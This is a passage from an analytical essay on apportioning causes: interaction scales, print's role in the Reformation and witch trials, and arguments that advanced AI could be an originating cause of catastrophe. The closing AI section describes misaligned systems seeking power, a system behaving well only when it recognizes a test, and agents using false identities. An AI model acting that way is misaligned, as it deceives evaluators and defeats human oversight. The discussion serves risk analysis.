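In World A, the technology is an amplifier because it adds 25 percentage points to a fragile society's risk and only 2 to a sound society's. World B differs only in that the technology adds 24 points even where institutions are sound, which makes it an originating cause.

In World A, a fragile society that has the technology faces a 30% risk. Removing the technology would lower the risk to 5%, averting 83% of it. Making the society's institutions sound would lower the risk to 3%, averting 90% of it. These percentages add up to 173%, so they cannot be shares of a whole, and there is no single answer here to how much of the risk is due to the technology. Someone who hears that removing the technology would avert 83% of the risk may conclude, quite wrongly, that institutions account for the other 17%.

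The total is so high because the two remedies mostly prevent the same catastrophes. Among 100 such societies, 30 suffer a catastrophe. At most 5 of those would have suffered it without the technology, and at most 3 with sound institutions. In at least 22, then, the catastrophe required both the technology and the fragility, so either remedy would have prevented it. Adding the two percentages counts these 22 societies twice, which accounts for the extra 73% (22 out of 30).

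Epidemiologists call a share of this kind an attributable fraction, and people make the same mistake with it in medicine. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people took fractions of about 25% for the major known risk factors for breast cancer to imply that known causes did not explain the other 75% of cases. Unknown causes can still contribute to more than 75% of cases. If a known risk factor produces cancer only in combination with an unknown one, the unknown one also helped cause cases in the 25%.

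In World B, removing the technology from the fragile society lowers the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, as before. If the government instead spent decades repairing institutions such as courts, hospitals and power grids, the risk would fall by only 5 points, from 30% to 25%.

Yet people in a fragile society could not tell from its own experience which world they were in, because in both worlds its risk was 5% before the technology and is 30% after. Records from other fragile countries would not help, because the two worlds differ only in the risk to societies that have both the technology and sound institutions. Telling the worlds apart requires evidence from places where institutions were sound when the technology arrived. For smaller harms such places may be easy to find, because some hospitals and power companies are much better run than others. For catastrophes the evidence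 will be mostly indirect, because we can't wait for several well-run societies to collapse before judging the risk.

This comparison also requires researchers to measure the condition of institutions before any collapse. If researchers in World B reclassified every sound society that collapsed as fragile, their reasoning would be circular and World B would look like World A.

Measuring it only once is not enough either, because of erosion. Institutions are fixed in the table, but a technology that makes sound institutions fragile moves a society from the second row to the fourth. In World A, a society that started out safe could end up with a 30% risk this way, even though the technology adds only 2 points while institutions stay sound. To detect erosion, researchers have to follow the same institutions over time and check whether they decline faster where people use the technology more.

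### Adding and multiplying risks

There is more than one way to measure how strongly the technology and fragility interact. One is to subtract the technology's effect in a sound society from its effect in a fragile one:

additive interaction = (fragile with technology − fragile without) − (sound with technology − sound without)

This gives 30 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 23 points for World A and 30 − 5 − 25 + 1 = 1 point for World B. On this measure, the technology and fragility interact strongly in World A and hardly at all in World B.

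The verdict can change if researchers compare ratios instead of differences. In World B, the technology multiplies a sound society's risk by 25, from 1% to 25%, but multiplies a fragile society's risk by only 6, from 5% to 30%. Fragility therefore makes the technology's effect about four times weaker as a ratio, but slightly stronger as a difference (25 points instead of 24). Both results are correct. They differ because a fragile society starts from a higher risk, which makes a similar number of added points a smaller multiple.

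World A shows interaction on both scales, since the technology multiplies the risk by 3 in a sound society and by 6 in a fragile one. But if the risk for a sound society with the technology were 6% rather than 3%, the technology would multiply the risk by 6 in both. A researcher who looked only at ratios could then report no interaction, although the technology would add 25 percentage points to the risk in a fragile society and 5 in a sound one.

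The additive scale is usually better for choosing what to prevent, because it measures how many catastrophes are avoided. Halving a risk of 30% saves far more societies than halving a risk of 1%. Ratios are more useful for guessing whether an effect found in one place will carry over to another with a different starting risk.

The definitions of an originating cause and an amplifier leave some room for judgment. In World A, the technology is "hardly more" dangerous to sound societies in that it adds only 2 points to their risk, but it also triples that risk. An extra 2 points might be tolerable if the harm were a week without electricity, but few people would accept it if the harm were human extinction. Well-run societies therefore can't ignore a technology just because it is called an amplifier.

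The four percentages also reveal little about how a catastrophe comes about, because many different mechanisms can fit them. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* points out that two yes-or-no factors yield only four numbers, while the general version of Rothman's model has nine unknowns. The percentages are enough to show that some catastrophes in World A needed both factors, but not that any in World B did, because the technology alone could have caused 25 of the 30 and fragility alone the other 5. To learn more, researchers need to study the steps between these factors and the catastrophe, which a threat model is meant to set out.

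### Can anyone divide up the blame?

People often want to give each cause of an outcome a causal weight, meaning its share of that outcome. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) argues that such shares usually make no sense for a single event. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But suppose one man only prepares the mortar while his partner sets the bricks. Comparing the amounts of the two materials would then be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thinks it is equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

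The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related point in 1988 by comparing such cases with physics. When gravity and an electric field both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate the acceleration each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. A plant's growth can't be divided between genes and environment in this way, because a plant with genes and no environment would not grow at all.

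World A has the same problem in a milder form. A sound society without the technology has a 1% risk. The technology alone adds 2 percentage points, fragility alone adds 4, and the two together add 29. The remaining 23 points are the additive interaction, and no calculation can show that they belong to one factor rather than the other.

Many scientists have tried to get around this by explaining the variation within a population instead. They usually use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the difference in height between people goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population. If everyone has the same version of a gene, it explains none of the variation, even if it has a powerful effect on height. The technique can avoid this problem only when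 the effects of genes and environments simply add up.

His objection matters for any technology that spreads everywhere. Suppose every country in World A has adopted it. Those with strong institutions now have a risk of 3%, and those with weak institutions 30%. An analysis of variance would attribute none of this difference to the technology, even though removing it would lower the risk by 25 percentage points in every country with weak institutions. Once every country uses advanced AI, a study that only compares countries could miss its effect in the same way.

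Northcott defends historians who say that one cause was more important than another. He thinks such claims can be precise as long as they include a stated alternative. He defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is the alternative, W is the background that stays the same, and E is the size of the effect or its probability.

Northcott's main example is the Nazi rise to power, for which he uses invented figures. Mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together give a Nazi government a probability of 0.8, while any one of them alone gives only 0.05. Without unemployment the probability would be 0.1, without Hitler's charisma 0.2, and without anti-Semitism 0.3. Subtracting each of these from 0.8 gives the causes strengths of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The strengths add up to 1.8, more than the 0.8 to be explained,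 but Northcott sees no difficulty in this because several causes can each be responsible for most of the same effect.

One objection is that the result depends on which cause a historian removes first. In World A, removing the technology from a fragile society averts 25 points, and then repairing its institutions averts 4 more. If the repairs come first, they avert 27 points and removing the technology averts only 2. Northcott replies that a cause can have several strengths, one for each background. The technology's strength is 25 points in a fragile society and 2 in a sound one, and both figures are correct.

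Averaging the two orders would give a single figure for each factor, 13.5 points for the technology and 15.5 for fragility, which add up to 29. These averages would be a poor guide for a government deciding what to do next, because no available measure averts 13.5 points.

The choice of alternative matters as much as the background. Northcott asks how much harm the international sanctions against Iraq did to its children. The answer depends on whether the alternative was milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action. The effect of advanced AI likewise depends on whether we compare it with no AI, with the same AI after two more years of testing, or with AI that only a few organizations may use. Two people who had different alternatives in mind could give very different figures even if they agreed about everything else.

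Northcott also uses his formula to argue that deep causes do not always matter more than recent ones. Suppose a minister has thirty possible policies, and investors' threat to withhold their money rules out the five radical ones. The threat explains why the minister did not choose a radical policy, but his own preferences explain why he chose this particular policy over the other 24. A necessary cause also does not have to be a strong one. A factor that raises the probability of a war from zero to 10% is necessary for it, but one that raises the probability from 10% to 90% is stronger.

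Northcott discusses a problem close to erosion in the case of Rome. The historian A. H. M. Jones ranked the barbarian invasions above internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall, partly because the invasions had caused some of the decay. Northcott answers that a cause is not stronger because it comes earlier in a chain, and that each cause should be assessed against the situation when it occurred. The background for the invasions therefore excludes the decay they later produced, while the background for the decay includes the invasions. A study of AI that held institutions fixed in their later, damaged condition would break this rule and leave out whatever AI had contributed to the damage.

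Lewontin and Northcott disagree less than it may seem. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance in another article, and his measures of causal strength are not shares of a total. When causes interact, Lewontin's argument rules out statements such as "AI was 60% responsible", but not the statement that this society would have had a 5% risk without AI and had a 30% risk with it.

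The greater difficulty is knowing the 5%. Northcott admits that historians can rarely run anything like an experiment. He also admits that his own chance of cancer looks low if he classifies himself as a thin person with healthy habits, and high if he classifies himself as a man with a family history of the disease. Similarly, a country facing advanced AI could look safe if it is classified as a rich democracy, and less safe if it is classified as a country with bitter politics and an old power grid. Courts sometimes have to compare causes anyway when they divide damages among several parties. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* shows that "a more important cause" has several meanings, so a jury may need to know which one applies under the law.

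### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study disasters divide risk in another way, which Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply to threats to humanity's survival:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, which in this example means that the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". *What could go wrong?*, a newsletter article, describes a 2023 United Nations report that used the same division. The report's researchers surveyed experts on 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe.

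Vulnerability is close to fragility, but exposure is a separate factor. A power company may run badly flawed software and still be fairly safe from hackers if it keeps its control systems off the internet. Doing so reduces its exposure without fixing the flaws or weakening the hackers' tools. People also knowingly accept exposure. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences.

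The multiplication signs can mislead, because taken literally they imply that a society with no vulnerability has no risk, however great the hazard, and that doubling the hazard doubles the risk everywhere. In both imaginary worlds, however, the technology multiplies the risk by different amounts in sound and fragile societies, and in World B the sound ones remain in great danger. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space uninhabitable, are so enormous that vulnerability hardly matters. No reform of institutions would protect a society from such an accident, so the only defence is to prevent it.

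They are more worried that researchers will look only for hazards of this kind. A small shock can bring down a society that is already vulnerable, so removing one spectacular danger may leave the overall risk almost unchanged. They add that a simple technical remedy can give politicians an excuse to avoid slower, more expensive reforms. This is a good argument against neglecting institutions, but it does not show that any particular danger from AI would be a small shock.

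AI fits into more than one part of the formula. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims is a hazard in the ordinary sense, but Liu and colleagues also list misaligned AI among the vulnerabilities that people create on purpose, and AI in general among the sources of exposure. They suggest that AI surveillance could help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but could also help a dictatorship find its opponents or expose a rival's hidden nuclear weapons. And if AI made countries less willing to cooperate, through unemployment, propaganda and automated cyberattacks, they would be less able to deal with other dangers, including climate change. That would be erosion, and someone who counted AI only as a hazard would overlook it.

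## How much of the Reformation and the witch trials can be put down to print

By 1500 some European cities had a printing press and others did not. Economists and sociologists have compared hundreds of these cities to estimate how much print affected the spread of Protestantism, and there are similar studies of witch trials. Some of the estimated effects are very large, but their credibility depends mostly on how the researchers accounted for other differences between the cities.

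### Cities with and without a press

Rubin recorded whether each of 756 cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The simplest comparison counts against print as a cause of the Reformation. By 1600, 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35 percent of the others.

But printers went where they could sell books, which usually meant large cities, and large cities were less likely to turn Protestant. Among cities with at least 10,000 people, 25 percent of those with a press were Protestant, against 16.5 percent of those without one. Among smaller cities there was almost no difference.

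Self-government and literacy, as well as size, could confuse the link between printing and the Reformation. A self-governing city might have welcomed both printers and reformers because no prince could keep them out. A city with many readers might also have welcomed both. Presses and Protestantism would then appear together even if printing had no influence on religion. Literacy could also have hidden an effect of print. Many of the people who could read in 1450 were churchmen, who bought a lot of printed books and had good reasons to resist Luther. The cities that attracted printers may therefore have been harder to convert.

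Rubin first adjusted for the differences between cities that he could measure, including population, self-government, the presence of a bishop or university, trade links, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. After these adjustments, cities with an early press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. He found practically no difference for 1530, which was odd because pamphlets should have mattered most in the first years. Rubin suspected that literacy was hiding the effect, but he had no figures for literacy before the press.

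### Using distance from Mainz

Printing presses were not handed out at random, so Rubin could not simply compare places that had one with places that didn't. He used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented the press, as a substitute for random assignment. Economists call this an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause.

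Distance from Mainz mattered because the early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners. They kept their mixture of metals for casting type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. In Rubin's data, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press, other things being equal.

Rubin first used distance and the other measured characteristics to predict how likely each city was to have a press. He then checked whether cities with a higher predicted chance became Protestant more often. The prediction leaves out whatever else drew printers to a particular city, including literacy.

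As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose cities near Mainz are 20 percentage points more likely to have a press than similar cities far away, and 10 points more likely to be Protestant. If distance affects religion only through presses, the 20 extra presses per 100 cities must have produced the 10 extra conversions. A press therefore raises a city's chance of being Protestant by 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percentage points.

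Rubin's actual estimates are below. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from his standard errors.

| Year | Cities compared | Effect of a press, ordinary adjustment | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz | Range for the last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 points | 52.1 points | 33 to 71 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points | 19 to 68 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points | 1 to 56 |

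These effects are large, but the ranges are wide, and the estimate for 1600 is the least secure. Rubin notes in a footnote that another standard method gives a negative effect for that year, though this could easily be due to chance. A statistical test also found no clear evidence that the ordinary adjustment was biased in 1600, so 11 points may be as good an estimate as 28.7. In the abstract of the version published in 2014, Rubin says that cities with a press were "at minimum" 29 points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, but the working paper's results do not support so firm a minimum.

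### Could Mainz have mattered in other ways?

The method fails if being near Mainz influenced a city's religion in some way other than through print. Rubin checked for this and found that cities closer to Mainz were no more likely to be self-governing, to have a bishop, to lie on water or to belong to the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance of mostly northern cities. They were not growing faster either. These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out differences he couldn't measure.

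Mainz was also the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor. In 1517 the archbishop was Albrecht of Brandenburg, who sponsored the sale of indulgences that provoked Luther's theses. People who lived nearer Mainz may have dealt more with his officials, and this could have changed their opinion of the Church independently of printing.

Another difficulty is that a city close to Mainz was more likely both to have a press and to be surrounded by cities that had one. If its preachers got their pamphlets from the next town, print still influenced them, but Rubin's method would credit the city's own press. He repeated the analysis counting any press within 10 or 20 miles and got broadly similar results, although distance from Mainz predicted these presses less well.

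In their survey of the field, *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016) say that economists could use more qualitative evidence when choosing and justifying their instruments. For Mainz, that would mean looking at what else travelled along the roads and rivers from the city, such as clergy, merchants and news.

Even if distance worked only through print, the estimates would mainly describe cities where distance determined whether a printer came. Cologne was the largest German city and would almost certainly have had a press even if Gutenberg had lived in Vienna. Rubin notes that distance mattered most for small cities. An effect found in small cities may not apply to large ones.

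The 28.7-point effect can't be right for every city, so we can't use it to work out what share of the Reformation was due to print. Rubin's full data include 178 cities with an early press. If the effect held in all of them, presses would have caused 51 conversions by 1600. Only 53 of these cities were Protestant by then, so almost none would have converted without a press. Yet 203 cities without an early press did convert.

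### Why the effect became smaller

The estimated effect falls by almost half between 1530 and 1600. Some of the fall could be due to chance, because the ranges overlap. The three estimates also come from different sets of cities, since the method drops regions where every city had the same religion in a given year. But Rubin found a broadly similar pattern when he limited the later comparisons to the cities in the 1530 sample.

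Rubin suggests that politics and the Catholic Counter-Reformation became more important as the century went on, and that more cities acquired presses. If so, his comparison became less informative over time, because a city without a press in 1500 might well have had one by 1560. He was increasingly comparing cities that got print early with cities that got it late.

His figures on pamphlets fit this explanation. Among German-speaking cities, 43 percent of those that printed religious pamphlets before 1530 were Protestant by that year, compared with 30 percent of the rest, though that gap could be due to chance. For the period from 1560 to 1600, there was almost no gap. About 72 percent of pamphlet-printing cities were Protestant in 1600, as were 71 percent of the others.

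An early press may therefore have made some cities convert sooner. If it changed only when they converted, it acted like a trigger. The 28.7-point estimate for 1600 suggests that it also changed whether some cities converted at all, but that estimate disappears under the other method. Even if cities with early and late presses had ended up identical, print could still have influenced both groups.

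### Competition among printers

Dittmar and Seabold asked whether it mattered how many printers a city had. Books were expensive to transport, so many cities had a local monopoly, while others had two or three rival firms. In their LSE post, they report that one more firm lowered a city's book prices by 25 percent. Printers who could no longer compete on price alone looked for something different to sell.

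Dittmar and Seabold used the titles of religious books to measure what printers sold. Titles at the time were long and descriptive enough to classify a book as more Protestant or more Catholic. Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief.

This could again be a coincidence, because a lively, open-minded city might attract both rival printers and Protestant preachers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competitors for reasons that had nothing to do with the townspeople's religion. That makes these deaths a more convincing substitute for a lottery than distance from Mainz. Using them, Dittmar and Seabold still found that competition promoted the new ideas.

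The press was much the same machine in a city with one printer as in a city with three, so part of what people attribute to the technology depended on how the trade was organized. This supports Johns's emphasis on the people and institutions around the press. Also, not everything print encouraged was harmful. According to the survey by Becker and colleagues, fewer than 55 percent of the cities that became Protestant passed such laws on schools and other public services, and those that did later produced and attracted more people notable enough for Germany's national biographical dictionary.

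### Luther's letters, visits and students

Ideas could travel through personal contact as well as print. In *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*, Becker, Hsiao, Rubin and colleagues (2020) reconstructed Luther's personal contacts up to the end of 1522, just before cities began to adopt his reforms officially. They used his surviving letters, records of his journeys and the University of Wittenberg's enrolment lists.

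Of the 300 cities in their main analysis, 36 percent of those with any contact with Luther were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6 percent of those without. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including whether a city had a press and whether it had printed Luther's works, cities that had received a letter from him were 13.6 percentage points more likely to be Protestant. Cities he had visited were 18.6 points more likely, and cities that had sent students to Wittenberg after his campaign began were 9.7 points more likely. When they also adjusted for a city's position on the trade routes, the results for visits and students held up, but the result for receiving any letter was no longer statistically significant.

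Konstanz and Überlingen, two towns on Lake Constance, show how such a contact could matter. They were eight miles apart and about 400 miles from Wittenberg, and both were small self-governing cities without a press in 1500. Konstanz had a Catholic bishop, which should have made it harder to convert, but it had exchanged two letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, helped burn the pope's decree against Luther, came home in 1523 and won a seat on the city council two years later. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had exchanged no letters with Luther and sent no students to Wittenberg, burned Luther's books, arrested visiting preachers and stayed Catholic.

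*Spreading Like Wildfire* (Becker, Hsiao and Pfaff, 2020) also simulates the spread of the Reformation between 328 cities, 68 of which were Protestant by 1530. The simulations started with Wittenberg and six nearby cities. When a city converted only after two of its trading neighbours had, the movement never got beyond those seven, because Wittenberg was too isolated. When only Luther's contacts could spread it, each contact needed about a 56 percent chance of converting a city to reach the real total. That is implausibly high, since only 36 percent of the cities he had contact with converted. The paper concludes that Luther's network and the trade routes together explain much of the movement's success.

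These simulations don't model print separately, so they can't show that the Reformation would have spread without it. Luther's contacts may have depended on print. By 1520 he was one of the most widely published writers in Germany, and some students probably went to Wittenberg because they had read him. Adjusting for whether their home town had a press does not remove this influence. Towns that already sympathized with Luther also had more reason to write to him or send him their sons, so the contacts were not random.

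Rubin's 52.1 points for a press can't be compared directly with the 18.6 points for a visit to rank print against personal influence, because the two figures come from different methods. With ordinary adjustments, which are closer to those in the study of Luther's contacts, Rubin found almost no effect of a press in 1530.

### Witch trials

The connection between print and harm is easier to trace with Kramer's *Malleus maleficarum*, because it urged secular magistrates to prosecute witches and justified torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention. Nuremberg's city council consulted it in 1489 while considering charges against local people, and officials in Trier used it in the early 1580s to justify and run trials. But witch-hunting began without the book. In 1484, three years before publishing it, Kramer helped convict two women in Ravensburg, who were then executed.

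A statistical study covers 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the *Malleus* between 1487 and 1650. The study examines what made a city more likely to hold its first trial in a given year, considering recent editions of the book, trials elsewhere, trade links, religious battles, weather and forms of government.

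The results are changes in odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20 percent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For rare events such as first trials, odds and chances are almost the same, so 30 percent higher odds mean a chance about 30 percent higher. The last column below shows an illustration for a city that starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

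| Factor | Change in the odds of a first trial | A chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recent editions of the *Malleus* one standard deviation above average | 29.7% higher | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| Direct trade links one standard deviation above average | 27.1% higher | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| Free or imperial city | 475.8% higher | 5.7 in 1,000 |
| Hanseatic city | 82.0% lower | 0.2 in 1,000 |

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. For the *Malleus*, an increase of that size means going from about one edition in the previous ten years to nearly three. Cities were also more likely to start trials if other cities nearby had recently held them. The largest effect was for cities whose trading partners were themselves well connected, but its size varied greatly depending on which other trade measures were included. Unusual temperatures and rainfall had no clear effect, which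 counts against the theory that townspeople blamed witches for bad harvests. The data leave out villages, where a failed harvest may have mattered more.

The researchers call the association with print modest, but they think their data understate it. They know where and when printers issued each edition, but not how many copies they made or where the copies went, so a city that had ten copies could look the same in the data as one that had none.

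The association they did find is also open to doubt. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 29.7 percent comes from comparing years with many editions to years with few. Anything else that changed across Germany at the same time, such as religious tension or the law, could have contributed. The researchers also tested whether cities closer to the places of printing were more likely to hold trials, and found no relationship. They argue that distance may not matter much because books travel well. That is plausible for a book that sold across Europe, but it leaves timing as the best evidence for print's influence.

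Printers may also have brought out new editions because people already wanted to hunt witches. The researchers point out that only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. So printers were probably not responding to local demand, though they could have been responding to demand elsewhere. When the researchers tried different time windows, they found no immediate association between new editions and trials. We would expect a delay if officials needed time to read the book and persuade one another.

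### Did print do more where institutions were weak?

These studies give fairly good evidence that print made a difference, but that is not enough to decide whether it was an amplifier or an originating cause. To decide that, researchers would have to estimate print's effect separately for well-run and badly run places.

Dittmar and Seabold came closest to testing whether print mattered more where institutions were fragile. The survey by Becker and colleagues reports their finding that competition among printers was especially important in cities ruled by princes, probably because ideas already circulated freely in self-governing cities and an extra printer added less there. The effect of print therefore did depend on the form of government, but cities under princes were less free, not necessarily more fragile. Many princes controlled their towns more firmly than the emperor controlled the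 Empire.

Rubin tested one interaction, whether the effect of a press depended on a city's population, and found none. His method also excludes countries where the cities in his data did not differ in religion, though these would be the most useful here. No Italian city became Protestant, even though printers were busy in Italy by the 1470s, while every Scandinavian city did. The estimates therefore come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire, where no single ruler could settle the question of religion. The contrast with Italy looks like amplification, since printing was followed by a religious split in the Empire, where central authority was weak, and by none in Italy. But Italy was politically divided too, and it differed from Germany in its language, its closeness to Rome and much else.

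Other researchers have measured how strong the Church was in individual towns. Cities with more monasteries were less likely to convert, perhaps because monks provided charity. In some towns as much as half the population may have depended on Catholic aid. Cities with old shrines to saints were also less likely to convert. These are useful measures of the Church's strength before the Reformation, but researchers have treated them as influences separate from print. The next step would be to check whether a press had less effect in towns where the Church was feeding the poor.

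The witch-trial study has the same gap. The researchers expected both free cities and Hanseatic cities to have legal experts who would resist Kramer's methods, but found far higher odds of a trial in free cities and far lower odds in Hanseatic ones. The difference is hard to attribute simply to bad or good government, because Hanseatic cities were concentrated in the north and east, further from the places that printed the *Malleus* and from the main religious battles. How some governments stopped the trials is a separate question.

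The researchers did not test whether print had a stronger effect in some kinds of city than in others. If a new wave of editions raises the odds of a first trial by 29.7 percent everywhere, it adds about 0.3 first trials per 1,000 cities a year where the chance was 1 in 1,000, and about 1.7 in free cities, where the chance was 5.7 in 1,000. Print would then have caused more than five times as many extra trials per city in free cities, but this difference follows from the assumption that the percentage increase was the same everywhere.

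### Conversion and bloodshed

Rubin and the study of Luther's contacts both measured a city's religion, while Dittmar and Seabold measured books and laws. None of them counted battles or deaths, and becoming Protestant was not a catastrophe. Many cities changed religion through sermons, petitions and council votes, and some then founded schools. The witch-trial study is closer to measuring harm, but it records only whether a city had held its first trial, so a city that tried one person counts the same as Bamberg, where a mass persecution lasted from 1627 to 1632.

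We also can't assume that more conversions meant more killing. France remained mostly Catholic and still had a long civil war. Violence could also depend on rulers' other problems. The economist Murat Iyigun used records of European conflicts over two centuries and found that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts between Europeans by about a quarter. His study measures violence directly, but it examines the effect of Ottoman conquests rather than printing.

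Nearly thirty years passed between Luther's theses and Emperor Charles V's first full-scale war against Germany's Protestant princes. Charles invaded in 1546 with the pope's backing and won on the battlefield. Then the princes rebelled, including some who had fought for him, and by 1552 he was fleeing to Italy. Print may help explain why there were so many Protestants for him to fight, but it does not explain why he waited until 1546 or why some of his allies changed sides.

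## AI as an originating cause: disaster in a well-run society

The argument that AI could ruin even a well-run society rests on three premises: AI systems will pursue goals over long periods with little human direction, some of them will be misaligned, and the misaligned ones will be capable enough to defeat competent institutions that try to stop them. Such systems could cause harm with fewer people involved than print, which could contribute to a war only through people such as the preachers who read pamphlets aloud and the princes who raised armies. If all three premises are true, a catastrophe could follow even in a country with honest officials, well-maintained computers and alert regulators, and advanced AI would be an originating cause.

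### From Butler to Carlsmith

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to dominate humanity. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines could eventually take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in 2002. He argued that people might build a superintelligent system, one far more intelligent than any human, and mistakenly "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". He assumed that the system's intellectual advantage would also give it the power to do so.

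Bostrom later added two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so making a system cleverer does not make its goals better. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but it kills them so that nobody can switch it off, and then uses their bodies as raw material.

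The paperclip story shows how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely one is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
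| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are one careful person's judgments, and they are useful mainly because a critic can say which of them is wrong.

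Carlsmith's 40% estimate for permanent loss of power depends heavily on how well governments and companies respond. If sound institutions lowered it to 4%, the total risk would fall from about 5% to 0.5%, and AI would look mainly like an amplifier. If they lowered it only to 30%, the total would still be almost 4%, and AI would look like an originating cause. Carlsmith did not give separate figures for well-run and badly run societies, so his estimate fits either possibility.

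### The steps between a local failure and extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what would have to happen between an AI system's first harmful act and human extinction. The act would need to have serious effects in the real world, those effects would have to spread widely, and attempts to stop them would have to fail. The damage would then have to reach the scale of a whole civilization, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Extinction is particularly hard to reach because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

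They also describe a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens if capability grows faster than control. But nobody has a common unit for measuring them, so the formula can't be used to work out when the gap becomes dangerous. Whether the gap is growing or steady, it could be safe or already dangerous.

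In their illustrative sequence, catastrophe occurs only if alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery all fail. Apart from alignment, these are mostly things that organizations do, which seems to favour the view that catastrophe requires weak institutions. However, the barriers may not fail independently. A system that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass its evaluation, and officials could then relax containment and oversight because of its good record.

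Permanent loss of human control would make a takeover a catastrophe even if it did not kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI is not in itself such a loss, as long as people can still take them back. Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden takeover, the "decisive" route to existential catastrophe, with smaller harms that accumulate until society can no longer recover. The second route belongs with institutional erosion.

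### What a printing press cannot do

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by operating computers and other tools, can write a message, choose who receives it, read the reply and try another approach. A printing press depends on people to choose what to print and to act on it. When town councillors consulted the *Malleus maleficarum*, they decided what to do next. If they rejected Kramer's advice, only a person could revise the book or take it to a more receptive council.

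Printers made choices, and their aims often differed from those of authors. Some reissued Luther's German Bible without his permission. But a magistrate could fine a printer or close the shop. An AI agent does some of the printer's work as well as the press's, and can do it without a person approving each step. This makes it harder to apply Johns's reply to Eisenstein, that people credit the machine with what its users did.

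The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think it is a mistake to treat large AI models as intelligent agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, they argue that a large model gives people a new way to use information that other people have accumulated. They class it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. If they are right, such a model is not the kind of thing that could seize power.

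Part of this argument still holds for the agents of 2026. An agent that invents false identities to win someone's trust is using a trick that people devised and wrote about long ago, and a person still assigns its task. But knowing where a system's abilities came from is not enough to predict what it will do when given a difficult task, tools and several days to work.

The comparison to bureaucracies is also not very reassuring, because bureaucracies can produce results that none of their officials wanted. Farrell and his co-authors give a good reason not to assume that every large model has goals of its own. Their case against the takeover argument is weaker, because that argument requires only that a system keep choosing actions that serve some objective. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, such a system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile.

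### Agents that went beyond their instructions

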